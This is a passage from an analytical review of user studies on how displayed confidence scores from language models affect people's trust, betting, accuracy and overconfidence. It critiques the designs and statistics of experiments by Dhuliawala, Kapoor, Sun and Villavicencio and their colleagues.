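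Losing streaks can also distort bets. In a roulette game in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!* (Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark, 2014), students raised their bets as losing streaks grew longer, while confidence ratings in a parallel experiment showed no such pattern. A run of misleading scores is likely to produce a losing streak. If participants in the question-answering game also raised their bets during losing streaks, the bets would understate how much trust they had lost.

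People also bet on their own judgement of the answer, not on the answer itself. Someone who sees a score of 20%, judges the answer wrong and bets 10 cents doesn't trust the answer but trusts the score a lot. The bet is therefore closer to a measure of trust in the score than of trust in the answer.

### What a run of bad scores did

The control group soon began to bet more than at the start, and its judgements improved. When the system showed five misleadingly high scores, people who had learned to follow the scores bet on the wrong side. Afterwards they bet less, even though the scores were reliable again. The researchers compared each person's bets before and after the misleading scores, allowing for a steady trend over the session and for neighbouring bets tending to be similar. They estimated that the misleading scores lowered bets by 1.4 cents.

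The table shows the results for different numbers of misleadingly high scores. Earnings are per question and are counted from the 19th question on, when the misleading run was over for every group.

| Misleading scores | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
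| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The control group's judgements were about as good as the scores allowed. By the last 20 questions, the group with five misleading scores had almost caught up, at 90% correct, but its bets were still 1.5 cents lower. Its bets were about a fifth lower than the control group's and its earnings about a quarter lower, so most of the lost money came from betting less.

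After nine misleading scores, by contrast, bets were only about 15% lower than the control group's but earnings were 45% lower, so bad judgements reduced earnings more than smaller bets did. The run of misleading scores seems to have left people unsure how to interpret the reliable ones.

The groups had only 27 to 39 people each, and the results don't change steadily with the number of misleading scores. For example, the group with three misleading scores had the fewest correct judgements after question 40 but earned more than the group with one. The drop in bets after a single misleading score was not statistically significant. The paper also reports a larger difference in correct judgements, 89% for the control group against 78% for the group with five misleading scores, but those figures probably include the misleading questions.

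Participants who had just watched the scores fail five times in a row had good reason to be careful for a while. Their lower bets cost them money because every later score was reliable, but they had no way of knowing that, so it would be a little unfair to call the bets a mistake.

Misleadingly low scores also reduced bets, though much less. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe people as more forgiving of right answers with low scores than of wrong answers with high ones, even though following the score costs the same in either case. But the two runs also differed in accuracy. The five misleadingly high scores all came with wrong answers, so on average the system had been right on only 7 of the first 15 questions, compared with 12 in the run with misleadingly low scores. People may have been reacting partly to a system that seemed less accurate, and not only to the misleading scores.

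Misleadingly low scores appear to have reduced people's earnings more than the size of their bets would suggest. From the 16th question on, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, while people who had seen misleadingly low scores earned 4.2 cents and those who had seen misleadingly high ones earned 4.0 cents. If low scores on right answers hardly changed the size of people's bets, much of the lost money must have come from worse judgements, or from placing the larger bets on wrong judgements. Perhaps people had learned that a low score can accompany a right answer and began to accept too many low-scored answers.

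Distrust also spread from one type of question to another. When only the trivia or only the maths questions had misleading scores, bets on the affected type fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other type by 0.53 cents. So people partly kept track of where the scores had failed, which would be useful with a model whose scores are more reliable on some topics than others. But the screen in this study labelled each question as trivia or maths, and chatbots don't label their weak topics.

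### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People used the scores to decide which answers to accept. The researchers trained statistical models to predict what a participant would do next, and a model given only the current score predicted acceptance or rejection correctly 82% of the time. Adding the person's history raised this to only 83%. History improved predictions of bets more, reducing the average error from 2.9 cents with the score alone to 2.0 cents. Always guessing the same amount gave an error of 3.2 cents, so the score alone was hardly better. The most useful item in the history was the person's average bet so far, which could reflect a habit of betting high or low as much as any trust they had gained or lost.

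It is harder to say how well people could still tell right answers from wrong ones after a misleading run, because the published results combine judgements of both. If the system is right 70% of the time, 92% correct judgements imply that people's acceptance rate was 73 to 89 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The 86% after five misleading scores implies a gap of 53 to 80 points. Because these ranges overlap, people may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may just have become more suspicious of all answers.

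The reliable scores also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than real models' scores usually do. The group shown five misleadingly high scores had the more realistic system, because those five scores lower the AUC over the whole session from about 0.96 to about 0.76, close to what Steyvers and colleagues measured for the internal confidence of real models. But a real model's confident errors are unlikely to come all in a row. If they were scattered through the session, people might settle on a steady level of caution instead of suddenly losing trust, but the experiment did not test this.

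None of the nine groups saw answers without scores, so the study shows people using scores but cannot show that scores have an advantage over unscored text. An unscored group would have been easy to beat anyway. Because the questions were invented, its best strategy would have been to accept every answer and be right 70% of the time, so a score with an AUC of 0.96 would almost certainly have helped. Readers of real answers can judge them using the text and their own knowledge, and in the medical study by Kim and colleagues they could also search the internet.

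An earlier experiment that Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as similar did include a group that heard no confidence score. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had 75 people in each condition accept or reject spoken answers to real search-engine questions. Some heard only the answer, some also heard the system's confidence, and others heard the answer, the confidence and supporting text. People who heard the confidence and a supporting sentence from Wikipedia were significantly better at judging the answers than people who heard the confidence without the sentence. This design can show what effect adding a score has, but the system extracted short phrases from Wikipedia rather than writing fluent explanations, so people who heard only the answer had little text to judge.

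The betting game also told people immediately whether each answer was right, which helped them learn what the scores meant and find out that some were misleading. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people similarly learned within 50 trials to correct for scores that were consistently too high or too low. A chatbot user who gets no such feedback might accept five wrong answers with high scores and trust the sixth just as much.

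## An exam taken with a model that shows its confidence

Unlike the betting game, the user study by Kapoor and colleagues used real exam questions and a real model's answers, and it included a group that saw no confidence scores. Newer models replaced the small open model they used, Mistral 7B Instruct, long ago, so its error rate is now only of historical interest. The design is still instructive because it compares the model's own scores with random numbers as well as with no scores.

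### The exam

The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States who spoke English as a first language. Each person answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the benchmark that Steyvers and colleagues also used. The questions and most of the procedure came from *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool that learns when to show each person a model's answer. There were three sets of 60 questions, with 15 per subject in each set: elementary mathematics, high-school biology, high-school computer science and US foreign policy.

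The screen highlighted the model's choice in yellow and gave its confidence in blue. The instructions left people free to use or ignore the model. Nobody could submit an answer in the first ten seconds, which was meant to make people try the question themselves. After each question, they got feedback on whether they and the model had been right. The base pay was $4.50, with the promise of up to $10 more for correct answers. (In the end everyone received the bonus.)

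| Group | Model's answer | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| No model | Hidden | None |
| Model only | Highlighted | None |
| Untrained score | Highlighted | The model's own judgement of its answer |
| Trained score | Highlighted | From a predictor trained on graded answers |
| Random score | Highlighted | Any number from 0 to 100%, with equal probability |

Each group had about 20 people, so the 181 participants made up nine groups. The other four groups presumably repeated the design with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so the comparison above covers about 100 people.

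Kapoor and colleagues first chose GPT-3.5. Bhatt and colleagues had selected questions on which it did well in three topics and badly in the fourth. It answered 91% of the computer science questions correctly, 89% of the biology questions and 87% of the foreign policy questions, but only 29% of the maths questions. Participants accepted its answers overwhelmingly often, which Kapoor and colleagues considered rational given its accuracy. This left little room for a confidence score to change participants' decisions, so the researchers had Mistral answer the same questions and based their main results on its answers.

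### Training a predictor on graded answers

The untrained score comes from the likelihoods of the model's verdict on its own answer, essentially the method Steyvers and colleagues used for short free answers. This procedure gives the model no information about how often such judgements are right.

The trained score adds that information. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect about 20,000 questions from 16 existing benchmarks. MMLU was not among them, so the exam questions were new to the predictor.
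2. Have the model answer them.
3. Grade the answers. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the model's letter with the right one. For free answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo did the grading.
4. Show the model each question and answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and adjust it to put more probability on the true grade. The adjustment changes only a small set of added weights, using a method called LoRA.
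5. Use 2,000 held-out examples to find a single factor that stretches or shrinks all the scores until they match success rates as well as possible.

The last step can improve calibration but not discrimination, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. The fourth step includes a penalty that keeps the adjusted model's text predictions close to those of the original model. Averaged over six models, the penalty cut the calibration error from 30% to 11% but raised the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.72.

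The paper compares untrained and trained confidence scores for Mistral 7B Instruct on 62 easy programming problems, though the training data contained no programming. The untrained score had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the trained score had an AUC of 0.70. Both were poorly calibrated, with errors of 53% and 56%. The model solved only 13 of the problems, so these figures are rough.

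Kapoor and colleagues compare the predictor to someone listening to a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. A listener who knows how often Alice makes mistakes in each language could estimate her chance of an error just by recognising which one she is speaking, without understanding a word. A predictor might likewise learn that certain kinds of question tend to be answered wrongly. To test this, the researchers kept the grades in the training data but replaced the model's answers with other, incorrect ones, so that only the questions could help to predict the grades. The resulting predictor did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. The trained score therefore depends on both the answer and the type of question.

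This also explains why one model can score another's answers. Mistral 7B predicted the errors of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B did. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-3.5, so the trained scores for its answers in the user study probably came from an open model too. Later researchers also used separate predictors. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz De Araujo and colleagues tested one across 12 language models and four prompt styles. Their predictor could also use agreement among several models.

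No group taking the exam saw the simplest confidence score for multiple-choice questions, the model's rescaled likelihoods for A, B, C and D. This score requires no training, and Kapoor and colleagues found that it performed well and improved as models became more accurate.

### What people did with the scores

People who saw trained scores agreed with the model more often when the score was higher. People who saw random scores generally agreed about as often whatever the score was. The untrained scores were mostly close together, so people had little variation to respond to.

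(The paper's text calls the trained version that participants saw "LoRA + Probe", while its chart says "LoRA + Prompt". The steps above describe the second.)

Average accuracy on the exam was about the same whether people saw informative confidence scores or meaningless ones. It differed most between people who had the model's answers and people who didn't. Kapoor and colleagues say that scores mainly helped the lowest performers and did less for average accuracy.

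They conclude that people are sensitive to informative scores. That is probably true, but the comparison with random scores is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if nobody in the trained group had looked at the scores, they would still have agreed more often with high-scored answers, because the scores tend to be higher when the model is right, and people who know the right answer agree with the model when it is right. If the other group also ignored its random scores, its agreement would not rise with them, because they have no connection to the questions.

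Data from the model-only group, which saw no scores, could settle whether showing the scores affects how often people agree with the model. Researchers could attach the trained scores to the model's answers afterwards and measure how much this group's agreement rises with the score. If agreement rises more steeply in the group that saw the trained scores, the difference is the effect of showing them. The published chart compares only the three groups that saw scores.

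Still, participants' comments indicate that some of them used the confidence scores. One said that the confidence "indeed helped me choose". The chart doesn't show how much the scores changed participants' choices.

### Reliance sensibility

The paper also has a measure that comes closer to showing whether people followed the model when they should have. "Reliance sensibility", introduced by Bhatt and colleagues, is the share of trials with a model answer in which the person either agreed with a right answer or chose something else when the model was wrong. It is calculated in the same way as final accuracy on yes/no questions, so it also depends on the model's accuracy and on people's general willingness to agree. GPT-3.5 was right on 74% of the exam questions overall, so a person who accepted every answer without reading it would score 74%. If one group scored 70% and another 74%, the second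 group might just have been less careful.

Kapoor and colleagues chart reliance sensibility for each group, with both Mistral and GPT-3.5, but they don't claim that confidence scores improved it. Bhatt and colleagues had found that people with lower reliance sensibility tended to make more errors, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.59 in two versions of their tool. Part of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined, since agreeing with a right answer counts towards both reliance sensibility and accuracy.

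When people reject a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, that is enough for reliance sensibility, but accuracy also requires them to pick the right option from those that remain. The table is based on a hypothetical model that is right on 60% of four-option questions, and it assumes that people guess among the other three options whenever they reject the model's answer.

| | No score | Score, only wrong answers lose acceptance | Score, right answers lose some too |
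|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | 20 points | 40 points | 30 points |
| Reliance sensibility | 66% | 74% | 68% |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 61% | 55% |

In the middle column, the gap doubles but accuracy rises by only three points. In the last column, people tell right answers from wrong ones better than they did without a score, but they get fewer questions right. So the flat average accuracy in the real study doesn't prove that the trained scores failed to improve people's judgement. The two acceptance rates for each group would show whether the scores improved it, but the paper's account of its results doesn't include them.

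With 20 participants per group, the study also can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy. If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, which would not be unusual for an exam like this, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. The three-point gain in the table would fall within that margin.

The finding about weak performers is even less reliable. Each person took the exam once, in one group, so the researchers could not measure individual improvement. They could only compare the lowest results across groups, and the bottom quarter of a group is five people. One or two participants who clicked through without reading could create the difference. People who know little could plausibly benefit most from seeing a confidence score, but they might also benefit just from being more willing to accept the model's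 answers.

### Personal cut-offs

In optional comments at the end, several participants described rules they had made up. One became "very skeptical" when the model's confidence was below 50%. Another agreed with the model almost automatically above 45%, but below that tried to remember relevant facts and reason through the question. A third distrusted the model at first because its scores were low, but later became comfortable with anything above 40%.

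These limits are sensible for deciding when to think harder, but too high for deciding when to switch answers. If a calibrated score gives the model's choice a 40% chance of being right, the other three options average 20% each, so a person with no knowledge of the subject should keep the model's answer. In general, if the model's chance of being right is p, a blind guess among the other three options succeeds with probability (1 − p)/3, which exceeds p only when p is below 25%.

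A person with some knowledge should override the model more often, whenever they have good reason to think their own answer is more likely to be right. Two participants described rules close to this. One relied on the AI "regardless" when they had no confidence in their own answer. Another switched only if the model's score was low and they thought they knew a different answer. Neither rule has a fixed cut-off for the score, and both would do better on this exam than rejecting every answer scored below 50%.

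The person who learned to accept 40% may also have been correcting for poor calibration. With feedback after every question, people could notice if answers scored 40% were right more often than that. The same score would mean something different with another model, so a cut-off learned with one system could work badly with another.

Kapoor and colleagues quote comments from across the groups that saw scores, but don't say which group each comment came from. Any of these cut-offs could therefore have come from someone who was shown random numbers. If so, rejecting every answer scored below 50% would reject half of the model's right answers.

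### What the feedback gave away

The first caution Kapoor and colleagues list is that feedback let people work out how reliable the model was without any score. They suggest that scores could have a larger effect on users who get no feedback.

The GPT-3.5 questions show how much people could learn this way. In the earlier study by Bhatt and colleagues, which named the topic of each question, one participant had expected an AI to be good at maths and poor at politics. The feedback suggested the opposite, so the participant stopped agreeing with the AI on maths and relied on it heavily for everything else. Rejecting every maths answer and accepting all others would accept 90% of GPT-3.5's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. This gives a reliance sensibility of 84.5%, compared with 74% for accepting everything. Treated as a score with two levels, maths and everything else, the topic label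 has an AUC of 0.79, better than the trained predictor's averages given above.

People could already infer from a question's topic how likely the answer was to be right, so a confidence score had to improve on that. The two sources of information overlapped, because the predictor had partly learned which kinds of question the model tended to get wrong. Mistral's errors may have been spread more evenly over the four topics, in which case the topic label was less useful in the main comparison.

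Feedback probably also helped people notice that the random scores were uninformative. Someone who sees the model answer correctly at 4% confidence and incorrectly at 97% will soon ignore the scores. Without feedback, they might follow them for all 60 questions. Removing feedback could therefore make good scores more useful and bad scores more harmful, but the study can't show by how much.

The results may also depend on the difficulty of the questions. MMLU is hard for people outside the field, and the large gain from having any model suggests that many participants knew too little to check its answers. People who know a subject better might make more use of a low confidence score because they can fall back on their own knowledge.

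Kapoor and colleagues note that people don't always process numeric confidence reliably, and that another format might work better. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (2025) reports a design study with three expert designers and 153 professional developers, which found a clear preference for colour-coded indicators over numbers beside suggested code. This doesn't show that colours lead to better decisions, and a colour can't be more informative than the score behind it. The paper also reports an analysis of over 24 million interactions with code suggestions, which found that a general correction of the model's scores did not, on average, make them more reliable.

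## Reasoning questions with and without the model's stated confidence

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) had nearly 400 people in each group, compared with only about 20 in the exam study. One group saw a model's answers, and another saw the same kind of answers with the model's self-reported confidence added. Everyone also stated how sure they were before and after seeing the model's answer, so the experiment measures how the number affects people's own confidence as well as their accuracy.

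### Questions built from facts

The questions come from a method in *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) for exposing false statements by language models. A program collects facts from Wikipedia's databases, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and combines them using logical rules, such as "if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C". Harder questions, such as whether the novelist Haruki Murakami and the singer Bob Dylan have won any of the same awards, require several steps. The right answer is known because the program derived it, but a language model has probably never seen the question and has to work out the answer.

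Sun and colleagues generated 10,000 such questions, spread evenly over ten subjects, and had GPT-4o phrase each one as "Is it true that…?" They then hand-picked 2,000 that seemed unambiguous, so that wrong answers would come from ignorance or bad reasoning rather than from the wording. A separate group of 545 people who answered questions from this pool without help got 66% right.

### Answer, then revise

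In the main experiment, 1,364 people recruited online each answered ten yes/no questions drawn at random from the pool. For each answer, they stated the probability that it was right, from 0 to 100%. They could then revise both the answer and the probability. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions, which determined what they saw before revising:

- nothing new, only their own first answer (the control group)
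- the model's answer, yes or no
- the model's answer and its confidence score

For each question, the computer chose one of three models at random: OpenAI's GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, or Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Participants could see the model's name on the screen. The models were prompted to reason step by step, choose yes or no even if unsure, and only then estimate the probability that the answer was correct, so showing or hiding the score did not affect the answers. Participants never saw the reasoning, so those who weren't shown a score had only a "yes" or "no" to judge, much less than chatbot users normally have.

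The analysis covers 1,161 of the participants: 396 in the control group, 386 who saw answers alone and 379 who saw answers with scores. Sun and colleagues dropped people who often gave probabilities below 50%, which makes little sense on a yes/no question because the other answer would then be more likely. (The supplement describes this rule the wrong way round, but the remaining people's average confidence of 68% makes the intention clear.)

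Participants earned $2.50 for taking part and could win a bonus designed to reward honest probabilities. The computer picked one question and drew a random number X between 0 and 1. If X was below the person's stated confidence c, they won the prize if their answer was right. Otherwise, they won it with probability X. For someone whose answer really has a probability p of being right,

chance of winning = c × p + (1 − c²)/2

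The chance of winning is highest when c equals p, so unlike the betting game, this payment doesn't push people towards the top of the scale. But the penalty for misjudging one's own accuracy is small. A person who is right 70% of the time and states 85% confidence lowers their chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points, or about six cents on a $5 prize.

Such rules also work less well in practice than in theory. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), whom Sun and colleagues cite for their scheme, found that explaining the incentives of a leading payment rule made people report their beliefs less truthfully, and their answers moved towards the middle of the scale. If that happened here, participants were surer than they reported. All three groups had the same incentives, though, so comparisons between them should be less affected.

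### The scores on display

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. The people who answered without help averaged 70% confidence and got 66% right, so they were overconfident by four percentage points. The models were far more overconfident on the same 2,000 questions. The last two columns of the table come from straight lines that Sun and colleagues fitted to accuracy at each level of confidence.

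| | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Right when 95% sure | Right when 85% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points | 71% | 44% |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points | 79% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 | 62% | 85% | 24 points | 76% | 61% |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points | 78% | 73% |

On average, participants in the scored condition saw a score of about 92% on answers that were right about 70% of the time. However, answers scored above 90% were right nearly 80% of the time, and the rest only about half the time. Even a reader who noticed only whether a score was above 90% could have used that to distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of roughly 0.65.

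The model's stated confidence is hard to interpret. When GPT-4o gave 95% confidence, about 71% of its answers were correct, and when it gave 85%, about half or slightly fewer were. Readers are unlikely to guess this from the percentages alone. These models are also old now, and newer ones may state their confidence differently.

### More confidence than accuracy

| | Control | Answer alone | Answer and score |
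|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before and after | 64.8% → 65.2% | 63.0% → 69.0% | 62.4% → 69.9% |
| Confidence, before and after | 68.1% → 69.2% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 68.5% → 84.5% |
| Overconfidence, before and after | 3.3 → 4.0 points | 3.7 → 8.7 points | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The chance to revise had very little effect by itself. The researchers estimate that the control group's accuracy rose by 0.3 points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.7) and its overconfidence by 0.9 points (0.3 to 1.5). The next table gives the effects of the other two conditions beyond these changes. Its last column gives the difference between those two conditions, which is the effect of showing the confidence number.

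| | Answer alone | Answer and score | Effect of adding the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +5.6 points (3.6 to 7.6) | +7.1 points (5.1 to 9.1) | +1.5 points (−0.9 to 3.9) |
| Confidence | +9.8 points | +14.7 points | +4.9 points |
| Overconfidence | +4.2 points (2.0 to 6.4) | +7.6 points (5.4 to 9.8) | +3.4 points (0.8 to 6.0) |

(The intervals follow from the published standard errors and test statistics. The paper gives no standard errors for confidence, which is the sum of the other two rows.)

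The confidence score made people about five points surer of their final answers, while their accuracy rose by perhaps a point and a half, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The difference in overconfidence was significant (p = 0.011 in the supplement, which the main text rounds to below 0.01). These results are compatible with a real accuracy gain of two or three points, and also with no gain.

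Most of the rise in participants' confidence came from seeing the model's answer rather than its stated confidence. It is reasonable to feel surer when a model agrees with you, but in the group that saw no confidence scores, confidence rose by more than the model's accuracy justified.

The "before" figures may be too low for the group shown scores. The supplement describes two stages, but people seem to have completed both for each question before moving to the next. Over the whole session, the group with scores gave its initial answers faster than the other groups, but not on the first question. This would be unlikely if people had answered all ten questions before seeing any help. Perhaps some of them put less effort into an initial answer when they knew that a model's answer and score were coming. If so, part of their improvement came from making up for that lack of effort. Comparing only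 the final answers avoids this problem but loses the correction for chance differences between groups. On that comparison, showing the score added 0.9 points of accuracy, 6.8 points of confidence and 5.9 points of overconfidence, a worse result than in the before-and-after comparison.

### When nearly every answer gets 95%

In a simplified example of how a number can have this effect, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. One reader can partly tell which answers are right and sorts them into two halves.

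| | Answers | Right | Reader's confidence without a score | Reader's confidence after seeing 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seem plausible | 50 | 40 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Seem doubtful | 50 | 30 | 60% | 77.5% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 82.5% |

Without a score, this reader is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.62. If every answer is then shown with a score of 95% and the reader moves halfway towards it each time, average confidence rises to 82.5% and overconfidence rises from zero to 12.5 points. The AUC stays at 0.62 because moving every rating halfway towards the same number doesn't change their order.

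A reader who looks up any answer below 70% confidence would check all 50 doubtful answers without the score but none of them with it, leaving the 20 wrong ones unchecked.

A few lower scores help only a little. Suppose five of the 30 wrong answers have a stated confidence of 85% and all other answers have 95%. The reader could learn that 85% always means an error, but the other 25 wrong answers would still have the same score as the 70 right ones.

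Fleming and Lau warn in *How to measure metacognition* (2014) that researchers often confuse people's overall level of confidence with their discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Even a simple correlation between confidence and correctness can change when only the overall level changes. Sun and colleagues' main result concerns the overall level.

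### Did people respond to the differences between scores?

The real scores varied more than those in the example, so people could have used them to decide which answers to follow. Sun and colleagues split their results by whether the model's confidence was above 90% and whether the person's own initial confidence was above the median. The table shows percentage-point changes relative to the control group, calculated from their estimates.

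| Person's first answer | Model's confidence | Model right | Accuracy, answer alone | Accuracy, answer and score | Confidence, answer alone | Confidence, answer and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 90% or less | 50% | −3.8 | −2.5 | +15.0 | +20.4 |
| Unsure | Above 90% | 77% | +15.1 | +21.2 | +15.7 | +29.7 |
| Sure | 90% or less | 52% | −4.9 | −3.9 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| Sure | Above 90% | 80% | +5.1 | +5.6 | +3.1 | +6.1 |

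People's accuracy improved more on high-scored answers even when they never saw a score, simply because those answers were better. The advantage of answers scored above 80% was 13.6 points without the score on screen and 15.3 points with it. In the supplement, Sun and colleagues take the larger gains on high-scored answers as a sign that scores help people tell reliable output from unreliable output, but the larger gains alone don't establish this.

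When the model's confidence scores were hidden, unsure participants became about 15 points more confident whether the scores were high or low. When the scores were shown, they gained 30 points on high-scored answers and 20 on the others. So they used the scores and adjusted their confidence in the right direction. This is the experiment's best evidence that a self-reported score can convey information.

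But low scores also made unsure people more confident, because a model that is 85% sure sounds like a good source to someone who is 55% sure. Answers scored 90% or less were right half the time, no better than these people had done alone (54%), so they had no good reason to become more confident. Their confidence still rose by 20 points, five more than without the score.

The most favourable accuracy figure is in the second row, where unsure people gained another six points when the score was added, making them about as accurate as if they had accepted every one of those answers. The paper doesn't test this difference between the two conditions, and with four subgroups, one is likely to look good by chance. The gain is still plausible, because an unsure person does well to accept an answer that is right 77% of the time, and showing "95%" is a good way to persuade them to accept it.

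### Right and wrong answers in one average

None of these splits separates cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong, and Sun and colleagues don't report agreement rates for each or an AUC for people's final confidence. As in the exam study, average accuracy can't substitute for these measures. The table gives two invented pairs of acceptance rates, chosen to match the two real groups' final accuracy, for a model that is right 70% of the time.

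| | Answer alone | Answer and score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 57% | 89% |
| Gap | 23 points | 6 points |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 70% |

With these rates, the score makes people slightly more accurate but much less discerning. They nearly stop judging the model's answers, which raises their accuracy because the model is usually right. Other rates would give the same two accuracies with a wider gap in the group shown scores, so the published averages don't show whether judgement improved or declined. The researchers recorded the data needed to find out: each person's first answer, the model's answer, the final answer and the correct answer.

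Accepting every one of the model's answers would have given about 70% accuracy, almost exactly what both groups achieved. This suggests that participants didn't combine their own knowledge with the model's answers well, since doing so should have made them somewhat more accurate.

### Borrowed confidence

People's confidence may also follow a displayed number for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI system that displayed its confidence, and 40 more alone. The system was not a language model. People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the system's and stayed closer to it when they worked alone again. Telling people after each prediction whether it was correct weakened the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that people imitate a computer's confidence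 much as they imitate a colleague's.

The experiment with reasoning questions shows no clear carry-over of this kind. First-answer confidence averaged 68.5% in the group with scores and 68.1% in the control group, so people's higher confidence seems to have been limited to the answers they had just revised. Ten questions may be too few for a habit to form. Whether the number expresses confidence or uncertainty probably matters too. Villavicencio and colleagues displayed uncertainty and found self-confidence of 4.09 out of 5 with a score for the whole answer and 4.25 without one.

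Extra confidence does no harm if all a person has to do is pick yes or no. It costs something when they decide how much to stake on the answer, for example how much money to invest or how long to spend on a plan that depends on it. Sun and colleagues make this argument with a general model, and a simple case gives an idea of the size. Suppose a person puts in effort e, gains e if the answer is right, and pays e²/2 either way. They will choose an effort equal to their confidence. With accuracy p and overconfidence b, the expected payoff is

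(p² − b²)/2

The payoff, calculated from each group's final averages as if everyone had the same confidence on every question, is 0.212 for the control group and 0.234 for both the people who saw answers alone and those who also saw scores. Seeing the model's answers raised the payoff, but adding the score did not, because the extra overconfidence it caused cancelled the small gain in accuracy.

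## Medical and law-test questions with scores for answers, steps or words

The published results of the experiment with reasoning questions are only averages over right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues report agreement rates for right and wrong answers separately, and they included a group that read the same text without scores. They also tested whether it matters what a score applies to. One score for a whole answer doesn't show which of its claims is doubtful, so two groups instead saw scores for individual reasoning steps or words.

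### Four versions of the same answers

The researchers recruited 275 people in the United States and kept the 192 who passed the screening and attention checks. All had used a language model before, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes/no questions, following the design of Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. They could open the links listed under an answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

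OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the answers in advance, four of them right and four wrong. One question was whether the FDA, the US drug regulator, had approved spironolactone for treating acne. It hasn't, but the model said yes in two assured paragraphs. (A careful reader might have noticed that one of the listed sources was called "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne".)

There were four groups of 48 people:

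- **No score.** People saw the text and the sources.
- **Whole answer.** The model stated how uncertain it was, and a red bar showed the number. For spironolactone it was 55%.
- **Steps.** The model split its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, and stated its uncertainty about each. The researchers adjusted these numbers with a published method and showed everything in an interactive diagram.
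- **Words.** Red shading marked uncertain words, with darker red for more uncertainty. People could point at a word to see its number, or move a slider to hide the fainter shading.

The word scores came from token likelihoods, averaged over the pieces of each word:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-likelihood)

A word with an average of −0.3 therefore gets 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, or 26%. In all three displays, a high number is a warning, the reverse of a confidence score.

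### Agreement with right and wrong answers

The table gives the raw agreement rates. The last column gives the gap estimated by the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for differences between people and between questions.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Gap in the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 82.0% | 47.2% | 34.8 points | 31.0 points |
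| Whole answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 20.5 points | 21.5 points |
| Steps | 81.6% | 50.6% | 31.0 points | 30.1 points |
| Words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 29.8 points | 31.3 points |

Of the three scores, the whole-answer score is the closest to what a chatbot might display. People who saw it accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones than people who saw no score. In terms of signal detection theory, their d′ was lower (0.57 versus 0.99) and their c was nearly the same, so they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones but about as willing to accept answers in general.

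However, Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether the gap between right and wrong answers depended on the display and found no significant effect, so their results do not prove that the score did harm. The gap shrank by 14 points in the raw table but by only 9.5 in the statistical model, and a study of this size has a margin of error of about 13 points.

The methods section describes these tests as restricted to the groups with an uncertainty display, but the results section refers to all four groups. If the methods section is right, nobody tested the gap in the whole-answer group against the gap in the unscored group. The raw table also seems to include trials that the main analysis left out. Its figure of 82.0% is impossible with 192 judgements, since 157 acceptances would be 81.8% and 158 would be 82.3%. The intervals beside the percentages are also narrower than 192 judgements would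 give.

People also rated their confidence in each of the model's answers from 1 to 5. Without a score, the average was 4.20 for right answers and 2.80 for wrong ones, a difference of 1.40. The difference was 0.96 with shaded words, 0.82 with the whole-answer score and 0.57 with scored steps. The paper reports no significant effect of the display on this difference either, though again it is unclear which groups the test compared. Still, there is no sign in any of the measures that a score helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

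The shaded words, by contrast, significantly raised overall agreement with the language model, from 67.4% to 73.0%. In the statistical model, acceptance rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers. The score in the earlier example had the opposite effect, making people warier of right and wrong answers alike.

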